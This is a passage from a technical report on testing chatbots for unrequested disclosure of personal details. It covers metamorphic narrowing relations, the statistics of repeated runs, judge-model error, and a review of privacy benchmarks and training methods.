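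These judges were given the items to look for, whereas PDC-Bench's judges had to identify a value and its precision without being told what was there. A tester using an invented record can set the first, easier task by asking the judge about each excluded detail in turn. A judge given the answer may read it into a vague hint, so there is good reason to make it quote the words that disclose the detail.

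Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, because people often disagree. On ten difficult answers that all eight annotators labelled, pairs of annotators agreed on the inferable level only 56.6% of the time. In *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), which concerns groups of indirect clues, two reviewers agreed in 70% of cases on whether a document passed, even though all the reviewers were researchers in language processing and privacy. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) surveyed 677 people about how private various texts were and found generally low agreement.

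In a narrowing test, people have to agree on whether an answer mentions Keller's economics degree, which is close to a factual question, but not on whether the degree is private, which is a matter of opinion. Mentions are harder to identify when the reader must infer the detail, so two people should label a sample of these cases before the tester relies on a judge.

### How extraction errors affect a comparison

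An extraction error can produce a false alarm or a miss, depending on the relation and on which answer contains it.

| Error | Subset relation | Exclusion relation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a detail in the wider answer | False alarm if the narrower answer also gives it | No effect on the result |
| Adds a detail to the wider answer | Can hide a violation | No effect on the result |
| Misses a detail in the narrower answer | Can hide a violation | Miss, if the detail was excluded |
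| Adds a detail to the narrower answer | False alarm, if the wider answer lacks it | False alarm, if the detail was excluded |

The subset relation is fragile because it needs both answers to be read correctly. Suppose both answers disclose the same three details, so there is no violation, and the extractor finds each detail with probability 0.8, independently in each answer. For one detail, the chance of finding it in the narrower answer but missing it in the wider one is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The chance of at least one false violation among the three is

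1 − (1 − 0.16)³ ≈ 0.41

The exclusion relation avoids this because it uses only the follow-up answer. Errors in the wider answer matter only when the tester uses that answer to check that the chatbot had the information.

The exclusion relation has a different weakness, which is that false alarms become more likely as the list of excluded details grows. If a judge wrongly reports an absent detail 1% of the time and the list has ten details, about 10% of clean answers will fail. If the chatbot over-discloses in 5% of its answers, nearly two thirds of the reported violations would then be false, even if the judge caught every real one.

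Errors of a single level matter most when the follow-up query narrows the request by granularity. For example, if the query asks for Keller's year of birth, a judge that misreads "1985" as "March 1985" will fail a correct answer, and one that makes the opposite mistake will miss a real violation.

The judge's consistent errors are harder to notice. If it never recognises a job from a description of its duties, it will leave the job out of both sets. The subset and exclusion relations will then hold, and repeating the test will give the same result. A second judge from another developer can expose some of these errors, but it may miss the same details.

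Other metamorphic tests suggest that false alarms will be common. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that of 967 violations checked by hand, 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input, which in a narrowing test would be a follow-up query that is not narrower. Comparing free text caused many of the others. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the software did not recognise that "unknown" and a similar reply meant the same thing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that the score used to compare two outputs becomes part of the oracle, so a fault in the score looks like a fault in the chatbot.

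Variation in the chatbot's answers adds to these errors. Fujita and colleagues had two models answer 1,000 samples five times each. The overall violation rate varied little between runs, from 10.8% to 12.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.8% to 10.1% for Qwen3-32B. But 24.8% of the samples for the first model, and 13.7% for the second, received different verdicts in different runs. Some of these changes must reflect real differences between the answers, and others may come from a judge that classifies similar wordings differently.

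A person has to read the answers to separate the two. Checking only the reported violations reveals false alarms but no misses, so the tester also needs to read a random sample of the answers that passed.

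## Running the test when the same question gets different answers

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, which complicates testing even if the judge model makes no mistakes. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or part of a word, and then usually picking one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 93 studies, that the hardware and software running the model can still cause some variation at the lowest setting. Testing only at that setting could also miss disclosures that users see at the normal one.

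### Why one pair of answers proves little

Suppose a record contains ten details, and a chatbot includes each of them in an answer with probability 0.2, independently and whatever the question asks. Narrowing the question has no effect on this chatbot. The chance that a given detail is absent from the wider answer and present in the narrower one is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The subset relation fails if this happens to at least one of the ten details, and the probability of that is

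1 − (1 − 0.16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

The relation would fail just as often if the tester asked the same question twice, so these failures are not evidence about the effect of narrowing the question. Counting the details is also unreliable, because the second answer will contain fewer details than the first in about 39% of pairs by chance alone. A tester who ran a single pair might conclude that narrowing the question had reduced disclosure.

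The exclusion relation works better when answers vary, because a detail that the narrowing cut out is an over-disclosure even if it appears only once. A pass is still weak evidence. If the narrowing cuts out five of the ten details, the follow-up answer will contain none of them with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so one run would pass this chatbot about a third of the time even though its answers don't depend on the question.

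Segura and colleagues reran the failures they found in Spotify and YouTube and kept only those that happened again. Doing the same with a chatbot would make the test miss more real violations. If a chatbot over-discloses in 10% of its answers to a question, a second run will repeat the violation only one time in ten, so the rule would discard 90% of the real violations found in the first run.

Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that two outputs may differ only because the system is random, so a tester cannot simply compare them. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) reports that existing tools treat each test run as an isolated event, and recommends viewing correctness as a distribution of outcomes. In a narrowing test, the tester would therefore measure how often the chatbot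 gives the excluded details.

### Comparing rates instead of answers

Software testers can use statistical metamorphic testing for programs with random output. Guderlei and Mayer introduced the method in 2007, using a program that calculates a function of the normal distribution. The tester runs the source input and the follow-up input many times each, then uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of results are related as they should be.

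In *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, Yoo applies the method to a program that chooses which features to include in a product's next version within a budget. The program searches partly at random, so its best selection can vary from run to run. The order in which the candidate features are listed should not affect the value of that selection. Yoo therefore runs the program repeatedly on the original list and on a shuffled one, and compares the two sets of values. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the program probably has a fault.

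Yoo's procedure passes the program when the test finds no significant difference, so with few runs it can easily miss a real difference and pass a faulty program. In a narrowing test, the tester expects the excluded details to become rarer, and equal rates are the sign of a fault. With too few runs, a real drop may not reach statistical significance, and the tester may fail a chatbot that responded well. In both cases, an interval for the size of the change is more useful than a pass or fail result alone.

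Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, point out that irrelevant changes to a question often alter the distribution of answers. A standard test may then report a statistically significant difference between two questions that mean the same thing. A narrower question always has different wording, so the tester needs to know how much difference wording makes by itself. A control that rewords the source query without changing its scope can measure this.

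### A worked test

Suppose a tester gives a staff chatbot a document containing eight details about an invented person, Maria Keller: her job title, three former employers, economics degree, date of birth, home address and mobile number. The tester then writes three queries.

| Query | Wording | Details it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "List Maria Keller's job title, former employers, degree, date of birth, home address and mobile number." | All eight |
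| Control | "I need Maria Keller's mobile number, home address, date of birth and degree, plus her job title and the companies she used to work for." | All eight |
| Follow-up | "What is Maria Keller's job title?" | The job title |

The narrowing excludes seven details. The shortest correct answer to the follow-up query is "head of purchasing", which contains none of them, so a good answer can satisfy the exclusion relation.

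Before running the test, the tester decides which answers to count and how high a rate to accept. Here the tester counts answers that disclose at least one of the seven details and accepts a rate of up to 5% for the follow-up query. The 5% limit is a judgement, and a tester who cared mainly about home addresses might set it much lower. Setting the limit in advance prevents the tester from choosing one that the results happen to meet.

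The tester runs each query 60 times from the same account, starting a new conversation each time. The runs of the three queries are mixed in random order so that an update to the model partway through would affect all three alike. The tester also records the model's version and settings, as Zheng and colleagues recommend, because commercial models can change without notice.

Suppose the results are as follows. The last column gives the range of true rates that fit each count at 95% confidence, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

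| Query | Answers with at least one of the seven details | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 51 of 60 | 85% | 74% to 92% |
| Control | 48 of 60 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| Follow-up | 9 of 60 | 15% | 8% to 26% |

In the remaining source and control answers, the chatbot refused the whole request. All 60 follow-up answers gave the job title, so refusals do not explain the low rate in the last row.

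For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The rate fell by 70 percentage points from the source query to the follow-up, with an interval of 57 to 83. It fell by 5 points from the source to the control, with an interval from a 19-point fall to a 9-point rise. Rewording alone therefore had little or no effect in this test, while narrowing the question had a large one.

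The chatbot still fails because 15% of its answers gave personal details that the follow-up query did not call for, and the whole interval for that rate lies above the 5% limit. A tester who looked only at the 70-point drop would have passed it.

If the interval had included 5%, the test would have been inconclusive and would have needed more runs. Zheng and colleagues describe AgentAssay, a tool for testing AI agents that allows an inconclusive result as well as pass and fail.

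The result applies to one question about one invented person. To judge the chatbot more generally, a tester needs many profiles and several wordings, and should run each combination more than once. Suppose 60 profiles, run once each, produce six violations. Six of the profiles may trigger a disclosure every time, or all 60 may do so one time in ten. Only repeated runs can distinguish these cases, and the difference matters to a developer trying to find the cause. In PDC-Bench, between 13.7% and 24.8% of the samples received different verdicts in different runs. In CIMemories, a benchmark for chatbots that store facts about their users, repeating the same prompts exposed more violations.

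### How much 60 clean answers prove

Suppose instead that none of the 60 follow-up answers had disclosed an excluded detail. It would be tempting to report a rate of zero. But if the true rate were 5%, the chance of 60 clean answers in a row would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If none of 60 runs over-discloses personal data, the true rate of over-disclosure is unlikely to be above about 5%, by the usual 95% standard, but it could be anything below that. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, which here is 3/60, or 5%.

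Sixty runs are therefore close to the minimum for testing a 5% limit, and all of them must be free of violations. To show that the rate is below 1%, the tester would need 299 clean runs. Ten clean runs would still be consistent with a rate as high as about 26%. If a chatbot answers thousands of questions a day, even a 5% rate could mean hundreds of disclosures daily.

### What the judge's mistakes do to the result

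These calculations assume a judge model that makes no mistakes. Suppose a chatbot over-discloses in 10% of its answers, and the judge catches 80% of these cases but wrongly flags 5% of the clean answers. In 1,000 answers, the numbers would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded detail present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

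Only 80 of the 125 alarms, or 64%, are correct. Clean answers outnumber over-disclosing ones by nine to one, so even a small error rate on clean answers produces many false alarms. The share of correct alarms falls as over-disclosure becomes rarer. With a true rate of 1% and the same judge, about 14% of the alarms would be correct.

The measured rate is also wrong, at 12.5% instead of 10%. If the tester has estimated the judge's error rates from answers labelled by people, a simple formula corrects for them:

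true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example it gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, as it should.

The correction can change a verdict. If this judge had read the answers in the worked test, the follow-up rate of 15% would become about 13%, and its interval of 8% to 26% would become roughly 4% to 28%. That range includes the 5% limit, so a clear failure would become inconclusive. More runs would help, but with only nine flagged answers it is quicker for a person to read them all. If all nine really contain an excluded detail, the chatbot still fails, and any cases the judge missed would only raise the rate.

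Finding no disclosures is also weaker evidence if the judge misses some. If the judge catches only 80% of disclosures, 60 answers with none flagged are consistent with a true disclosure rate of up to about 6%, instead of 5%.

### What metamorphic tests of language models have found

Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023) built *METAL*, an early framework for testing language models this way. They generated 273 relations covering six tasks, such as summarizing text and detecting toxic comments, and applied them to Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. Most relations required the answer to stay the same after a change that should not matter, such as swapping letters or replacing words with synonyms.

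They also gave each model the same inputs 20 times to measure how much its answers varied. PaLM's answers were almost identical on every task except retrieving information from a text, where they varied more than the other two models' answers. Variation therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so a tester cannot assume that one measurement applies to every task and model.

Some of the failure rates are hard to interpret. Llama 2 violated 99% of the relations for summaries, but the researchers counted two summaries as different whenever their similarity score fell below 0.6. They did not check by hand how many violations were real faults.

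*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* reports 561,267 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, an open model, using 36 metamorphic relations. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The failure rate ranged from 0% to 80% across relations. Across tasks, it ranged from 12% for answering questions about a text to 32% for identifying how two things in a text are related. GPT-4 failed least often, at 14%.

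These models are well behind those of late 2026, so their failure rates are mainly of historical interest. The lessons about method are more useful now, especially those about false alarms. Overall, 38% of the violations the researchers checked by hand were false alarms, but the same team's paper on its testing tool, *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), gives a range from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. A single average is therefore a poor guide to a new relation such as narrowing, and testers would have to measure its false-alarm rate themselves.

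The researchers also compared the results of the metamorphic tests with known correct answers for the source inputs. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held although the model's original answer was wrong, so a pass does not show that the model answered correctly. In about 11%, the relation failed although the original answer was right, which suggests that the altered input exposed a fault that an ordinary test would have missed.

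To see how much of this was chance, the researchers reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times.

| Failures in ten runs | Share of the tests |
|---|---|
| All ten | 28% |
| Six to nine | 34% |
| Five or fewer | 38% |

The researchers concluded that randomness was not a major concern, since 62% of the tests they reran failed in most runs. That conclusion is reasonable for estimating an overall failure rate from many thousands of tests, but too optimistic for a decision about one question, because more than a third of the violations were absent from at least half of the runs. The researchers reran only the failures, so the results do not show how many passes would have failed on another attempt.

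Repetition did not separate real faults from false alarms either. Among the violations that people had checked, 21% of the real faults appeared in all ten runs, compared with 23% of the false alarms and 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty change to the input. A bad follow-up input is the same in every run, so it tends to keep producing the same violation. The same would happen in a narrowing test if the follow-up query were not actually narrower, and 60 runs would only make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion.

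A relation can also be sound in general but fail for particular inputs. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a calculator in *Bug or not Bug?*. Multiplying two numbers by a constant greater than one should increase their sum, but if both numbers are zero, the sum stays the same and a correct calculator breaks the relation. To find such cases, they look for patterns in the inputs that cause violations. If a relation fails every time and they find no obvious fault, they assume it does not apply. This assumption would be dangerous for a chatbot, because a chatbot that always added Keller's mobile number would also fail every time. Checking the shortest correct answer against the relation, as in the worked test, distinguishes a relation that does not apply from a chatbot that always over-discloses.

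### Whether anyone has tested privacy this way

Metamorphic testing of language models has so far concentrated on faults other than over-disclosure. Hyun and colleagues considered privacy but left it out because, they argued, evaluating it requires more than a model's outputs, such as an analysis of how developers train and deploy the model. That is true of some privacy risks, including the extraction of training data, but a narrowing test needs only the model's outputs and a record that the tester invented.

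*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* also catalogues 191 relations from 44 papers published up to June 2024. None of the 24 tasks it covers concerns privacy, and no relation requires a narrower question about a person to return fewer personal details. The most common requirement is that the answer stay the same.

A few of the relations are similar in form to narrowing tests. One removes a sentence from a text and checks that a program listing the names in the text drops those from that sentence. This shortens the source material, whereas a narrowing test leaves the record unchanged and reduces what the user asks for. Another replaces a person or thing with a broader category and checks that the model describes its relationship to something else in the same or coarser terms, which resembles narrowing by granularity. A third combines two questions and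 checks that both are answered. This reverses narrowing, but it tests for missing information rather than extra information.

The survey by Zheng and colleagues runs to April 2026 and includes 70 studies that test language models. It groups their applications under factual errors, fairness, robustness, computer code, and agents and dialogue, with no category for privacy. The closest match to the subset relation is in MRSQLGen, a tool that checks database queries a language model has written from questions in plain English. It rewords the question, runs the queries for both versions, and checks whether one set of results equals, contains or is contained in the other. Because the outputs are database records, the comparison is as simple as it was for web APIs and doesn't require finding details in prose.

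Zheng and colleagues report that studies often run each test only once or a few times, and they call for repeated runs, comparisons of distributions and significance tests. The worked test above uses all three, but its figures are invented. Neither the catalogue nor the survey lists a study that ran such a test on personal details. Both searches used metamorphic testing terms, so they could have missed privacy research that compared related questions under another name.

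## What experiments show about chatbots volunteering personal details

Privacy researchers have compared what language models disclose under related conditions, though they don't call this metamorphic testing. Most of their benchmarks give a model more personal information than a task needs and count what ends up in the answer. The experiments below show how often models include unneeded details and which changes to a test raise or lower that rate, but none of them compares a question about a person with a narrower one while holding everything else constant.

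### One profile, many tasks

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can build up a long record about its user. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested what models do with such a record. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, such as an income, a medical condition or a divorce case number. They then gave a model one person's whole record and asked it to write a message for that person to a particular recipient, with about 46 such tasks per person. A request to a financial adviser should mention the person's income but not their high blood pressure, and the reverse is true of a request for a medical check-up.

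The researchers used GPT-5 to label which details each task needed. It labeled every combination of detail and task from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned, and the researchers kept a label only if it was the same for all three. For an average task, about 7 details were necessary and 84 were inappropriate. The researchers left out the other 56 or so, which had no agreed label.

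Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then listed the details in each message. It counted a detail only if the message stated the entire value, ignoring hints and partial values. The violation rate is the share of details that a model disclosed at least once in a task where they were inappropriate, over five runs of every task. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that a message included.

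| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate but also left out the most necessary details. Across the models, though, the trade-off between avoiding violations and being complete was weak. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were almost equally complete, yet Qwen's violation rate was nearly three times GPT-5's. None of the models tested in this or the other experiments in this section is among the strongest of late 2026.

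A violation rate of 69% does not mean that 69% of messages leaked something, because the score accumulates. In one run of a single task, GPT-5 disclosed 0.1% of the details inappropriately. The figure was 9.6% after one run of 40 tasks and 25.1% after five runs. Much of this increase follows from the definition, since a detail that leaks once counts from then on. Suppose a model discloses each inappropriate detail in 0.25% of its messages, independently. The share disclosed at least once after 40 messages, and after 200, would be

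1 − (1 − 0.0025)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.10

1 − (1 − 0.0025)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The increase shows that different details leak in different runs, but it is not evidence that GPT-5 becomes less careful with use. A tester who ran each task once would have missed more than half of the details that five runs exposed. The accumulated figure still matters to the user, because each detail could have reached someone who should not have had it.

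The models were better at choosing the right area of life than at choosing details within it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial details, but over five runs it also disclosed 14.3% of the inappropriate ones. Some leaks crossed from one area to another. One message about a change in finances gave the date a doctor had increased the person's blood pressure medication, and a message to a landlord mentioned a suspended nursing licence. Because leaks within the right area were more common, a narrowing test should exclude some details that are close to the question, such as Keller's former employers when the question is about her present job. A test that excluded only her home address might miss such leaks.

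No task in CIMemories is a narrower version of another. The recipient and purpose change along with the necessary details, so the results can't show the effect of narrowing alone. A tester could measure that effect with the same profiles by keeping the recipient and purpose fixed, for example by asking for a message to the financial adviser covering income and employment, and then for one covering only income.

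In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) decided against using CIMemories for their experiments, partly because many of its memories depend on each other. For example, one memory records that "she" began weekly therapy, and only earlier memories make it clear that "she" is the user's girlfriend. The other reason they give is that much of the released data has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

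The first problem is most serious when a tester removes or rearranges memories, because a detail may then seem to belong to the wrong person. Some of the missing labels may be deliberate, because the researchers left a detail unlabelled whenever the three viewpoints disagreed. GPT-5 both supplied the labels and was one of the models tested, which may have worked in its favour.

### Adding details that the task does not need

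A tester can also keep the task fixed and change the record. Mireshghallah and colleagues did this with GPT-5 and five of the profiles, holding the number of necessary details constant and gradually adding inappropriate ones, starting from none. Violations rose steadily, while completeness stayed the same. This is the opposite of a narrowing test, because the records are nested and the requests are identical.

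*It Takes Two* (2026) turns this idea into a formal requirement. Let T be the task, A the details that the answer may use and D the details that it should not. If π(· | …) is the probability distribution of the model's answers for a given input, the ideal is

π(· | A, D, T) = π(· | A, T)

The equation means that adding the disallowed details should not change how likely each answer is. The model must also complete the task, because a model that ignored the record entirely would satisfy the equation.

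This is a metamorphic relation, though not named as one, and it resembles the deletion relation for web pages. It is stricter than the exclusion relation because it also rules out effects that no reader would notice, such as the traces of private notes that Fairoze and colleagues detected with a classifier. A tester could use it alongside a narrowing test, but would have to compare many answers from each version of the record.

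Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested models on questions that the stored memories should not affect. Each of their 200 tests of this kind combined 4 to 16 memories with a question from another area of the user's life. The model answered three times, and a judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far the memories had inappropriately influenced it. The model failed the test if any answer scored 3 or more.

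The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering. Because a single bad answer out of three counted as a failure, a model with a 53% failure rate could have given bad answers as little as 18% of the time.

The researchers generated the tests by searching for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these figures do not estimate how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. When they swapped the memories at random between tests, the failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level. The score also measures influence rather than disclosure, and only the user reads the answer, so it is closer to a measure of relevance than of privacy.

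PersistBench also includes 100 tests in which the model does need a memory. They show that some models avoid irrelevant memories partly by rarely using memories at all. GPT-4o failed only 13% of the tests with irrelevant memories but 53% of those that required a memory, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% and 2%.

Hannoon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used PersistBench to compare ways of supplying memories to seven models. Removing memories whose wording had little in common with the question cut the average failure rate on irrelevant memories from 56.2% to 24.4%, but it raised the rate of failure to use a needed memory from 23.3% to 71.3%. Grouping the memories under headings such as health and finance lowered the failure rate on irrelevant memories by only 8.8 percentage points, but it also slightly lowered the rate of failure to use a needed one.

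### Changing the wording or length of the request

Fu, Qin and colleagues came closer to a narrowing test in a *CI-Work* experiment that changed the wording of a request but kept the recipient and task the same. Their benchmark has 125 workplace tasks for AI agents. In one, a data scientist asks an agent to email the head of department to request money for more processors. The agent can search simulated emails, chats and calendars. By default, each task has four essential entries, such as figures for current processor use, and four sensitive ones, such as how long the data scientist spent playing video games while the system was down.

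A judge model checked which entries appeared in the final message. Of the nine models tested, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest disclosure rate, with at least one sensitive entry in its message in 15.8% of tasks, and Grok-3 had the highest, at 50.9%. GPT-5's rate was 27.8%, and its messages contained 93% of the essential entries.

The researchers then had the user tell GPT-5 that the task was important and to be thorough, and disclosure of sensitive entries rose substantially. When the user also pointed the agent to particular information sources, the share of tasks with a disclosure nearly doubled. The messages also included fewer of the essential entries.

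Disclosure rose when the prompt asked the chatbot to be thorough, even though the scope of the request stayed the same and the department head still had no need to know about the video games. As with the prompts in PDC-Bench, a tester should therefore use the same language about effort and detail in both queries.

Length has a similar effect. In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) added invented sensitive facts, such as suicidal thoughts or homelessness, to published medical case reports and then asked models questions about the patients' care. A small language model trained for the purpose checked whether each answer revealed the invented facts, and GPT-5-mini graded the answer's usefulness from 0 to 5.

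When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-5-nano revealed at least one planted fact in 54.6% of its answers. When the researchers also limited answers to 100 words, the rate fell to 14.8%, while the usefulness score fell only from 4.88 to 4.53. The true reduction may have been larger, because the automatic judge missed many leaks in long answers. In a sample of GPT-5-nano's answers, the judge flagged 28% and human readers flagged 41%. For most of the other models in the sample, the judge flagged more answers than people did.

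Only the word limit changed, not the question or the record, so this experiment doesn't test narrowing either. Narrower questions usually get shorter answers, which leave less room for extra details. To separate the effect of narrowing from the effect of length, a tester could rerun the source query with a word limit that matches the typical length of the follow-up answers. The tester needs this control only to explain a fall in disclosure, not to check the exclusion relation.

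Without the privacy instruction, models in MedPriv-Bench revealed a planted fact in 70% to 98% of answers. These rates need careful interpretation because the researchers wrote the questions so that the planted facts would improve the answers. In one example, a patient lives in a car and can't refrigerate an injected medicine. The researchers' preferred answer mentions only "proper medication storage", which protects the patient's privacy but could omit the reason the usual advice won't work. As with the warfarin warning, the reader may need a detail that nobody asked for. If the reader is the patient, the fuller answer reveals no personal details they didn't already know.

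Instructions to protect privacy had mixed effects across these studies. The table shows the share of tasks or answers with at least one leak, along with each study's measure of usefulness.

| Study | Model | Leaks without and with the instruction | Usefulness without and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 27.8%, 21.3% | 93.0%, 81.0% of essential entries |
| Guan and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | 70.2%, 54.6% | 4.89, 4.88 out of 5 |
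| Guan and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0%, 61.4% | 4.71, 4.60 out of 5 |
| Guan and colleagues | Qwen 3.6 | 85.5%, 85.6% | 4.54, 4.48 out of 5 |

Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 four versions of the prompt and found that every reduction in violations came with lower completeness. They concluded that models given such instructions share everything or nothing, which is a broader claim than their evidence supports. GPT-5-nano's results suggest that violations can fall without a loss of completeness, although a five-point scale could hide small losses.

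### Longer conversations

In the experiments described so far, each model wrote a single answer or message. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) used the CIMemories profiles to study conversations between two AI agents. One agent represents a person and starts the conversation, and the other plays a role such as a landlord or psychiatrist. Each has access only to its own record. They created 4,410 combinations of two profiles and a task, and ran conversations of one or six rounds. The leakage rate is the share of inappropriate details that are disclosed in full at any point in the conversation.

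For one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the leakage rate roughly tripled, from 1.6% after one round to 4.9% after six. It rose by a factor of 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and did not rise for the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B. The finding that leakage grows with the length of a conversation therefore depends heavily on one of the three models.

In the six-round conversations, nearly every model leaked most in the first or second round and less in each later one. The total still grew because a detail can't be withdrawn once the other agent has it. Pulipaka and colleagues placed 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations and found that models failed on the final answer about as often as they did on a single question. These results are compatible because the six-round total includes every disclosure, while Pulipaka and colleagues assessed only the final answer.

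A six-round conversation is loosely wider than a one-round conversation, but the exclusion relation can't be tested on the pair. The agents make up the later questions as they go, so no fixed set of details belongs only to the longer conversation. The subset relation would also work poorly, because in matched runs with the same agents and task, only about 10% of the details leaked in the first round were the same.

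### Training models to disclose less

*It Takes Two* describes SELFCI, a method of training a model to withhold inappropriate details without leaving out necessary ones. For each training task, the model first generates explanations of why the permitted details belong in the answer and why the others do not. Two copies of the model then act as teachers. One receives the explanations for including details, and the other receives those for withholding them. Training moves the original model towards answers to which both teachers assign high probability.

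For the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this training reduced the violation rate after 48 CIMemories tasks from about 26% to below 5%. The training tasks came from a different dataset, so the model had not just learned the benchmark's answers. On held-out tasks from the training dataset, its score for withholding unneeded details rose from 58.1% to 85.2%, while its score for including necessary ones fell only from 65.8% to 64.1%. This suggests that the violation rate did not fall just because the model shared less of everything.

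The researchers also trained the model directly on the equation above, so that it would answer as if the disallowed details were absent. It became better at withholding details, but its score for including necessary ones dropped substantially.

The benefit varied between models. On PrivacyLens, an older benchmark for AI agents, SELFCI reduced the leakage rate of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 56.6% to 47.1%, but the rate for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct rose slightly, from 25.8% to 26.8%. Guan and colleagues also found that training helped. After they trained a medical model, Med42-v2-8B, on examples from their own benchmark, the share of its answers with a leak fell from 85.5% to 50.5%, and its usefulness score rose from 3.87 to 4.25. Developers can therefore correct over-disclosure at least in part, although even the improved rates would be far too high for a hospital.

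### Who decides what is appropriate

Most of these benchmarks invoke the theory of contextual integrity. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier works and argued that they apply the theory inadequately. Two of the nine, ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, set the pattern for later tests. ConfAIde (2023) reported that GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time, though this figure is now only of historical interest. PrivacyLens (2024) showed that a model can answer questions about privacy correctly and still leak information when it carries out a task. That is a good reason to test what models write, as later benchmarks do, instead of asking them what they would do.

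Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that much of this research treats privacy as withholding sensitive or unnecessary data, which contradicts the theory. They also object that researchers substitute laws or survey answers for social norms without asking whether the norms themselves are legitimate. The second objection also applies to CIMemories, which appeared after their review, because its labels come from a model imitating three attitudes to privacy rather than from social norms.

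These objections limit what the benchmarks can establish about privacy, but they weaken a narrowing test less, because it leaves appropriateness to a separate judgment. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that researchers may measure data minimization or similar goals, provided they do not present the result as contextual integrity.

Their more relevant criticism is that none of the nine works tested whether rewording a prompt would change the results, although language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording. A narrowing test measures this effect with a reworded control query.

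### Reports about public chatbots

These benchmarks all use invented people or facts, but public chatbots have also reportedly given out real people's contact details. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes a test by the technology site Futurism in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave correct and current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures. This is a serious privacy failure, but a narrowing test would not flag it, because the testers had asked for the addresses and the answers did not go beyond the question.

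Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave out an outdated address and phone number for the journalist who wrote the article. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes continuing research into how people can use chatbots to find personal information.

These reports are good evidence that public chatbots can return real contact details. They don't show how often chatbots volunteer them, because that depends on what the user asked. PDC-Bench comes closer to measuring this. It found that 38% of unrestricted answers exposed an attribute the task didn't need, but it used invented profiles supplied with the prompt. A direct test would be to ask a public chatbot for, say, a local official's current post and check whether the answer also gave a home address.

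## Personal data passed between a chatbot and its tools without being needed

When a colleague asks for Keller's job title and the staff directory returns her whole record, the model receives her mobile number and home address, even if its answer gives only the title. If the colleague then asks for a meeting room and the chatbot puts Keller's number in the booking notes, the booking service receives the number too. Neither transfer appears in the chatbot's answers, so a tester has to record what passes between the chatbot and its tools.

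### Exposure and leakage

Kodathala and colleagues distinguish exposure, the personal data that enters a model's input, from leakage, the personal data that reaches an output where it should not be. They compare unnecessary exposure to excessive data exposure in web APIs, where the client has to filter the record, as the model does here.

Exposure is easier to measure than leakage because a tester can count what the model received, whatever the model does next. Leakage also depends on the model and the wording of the request.

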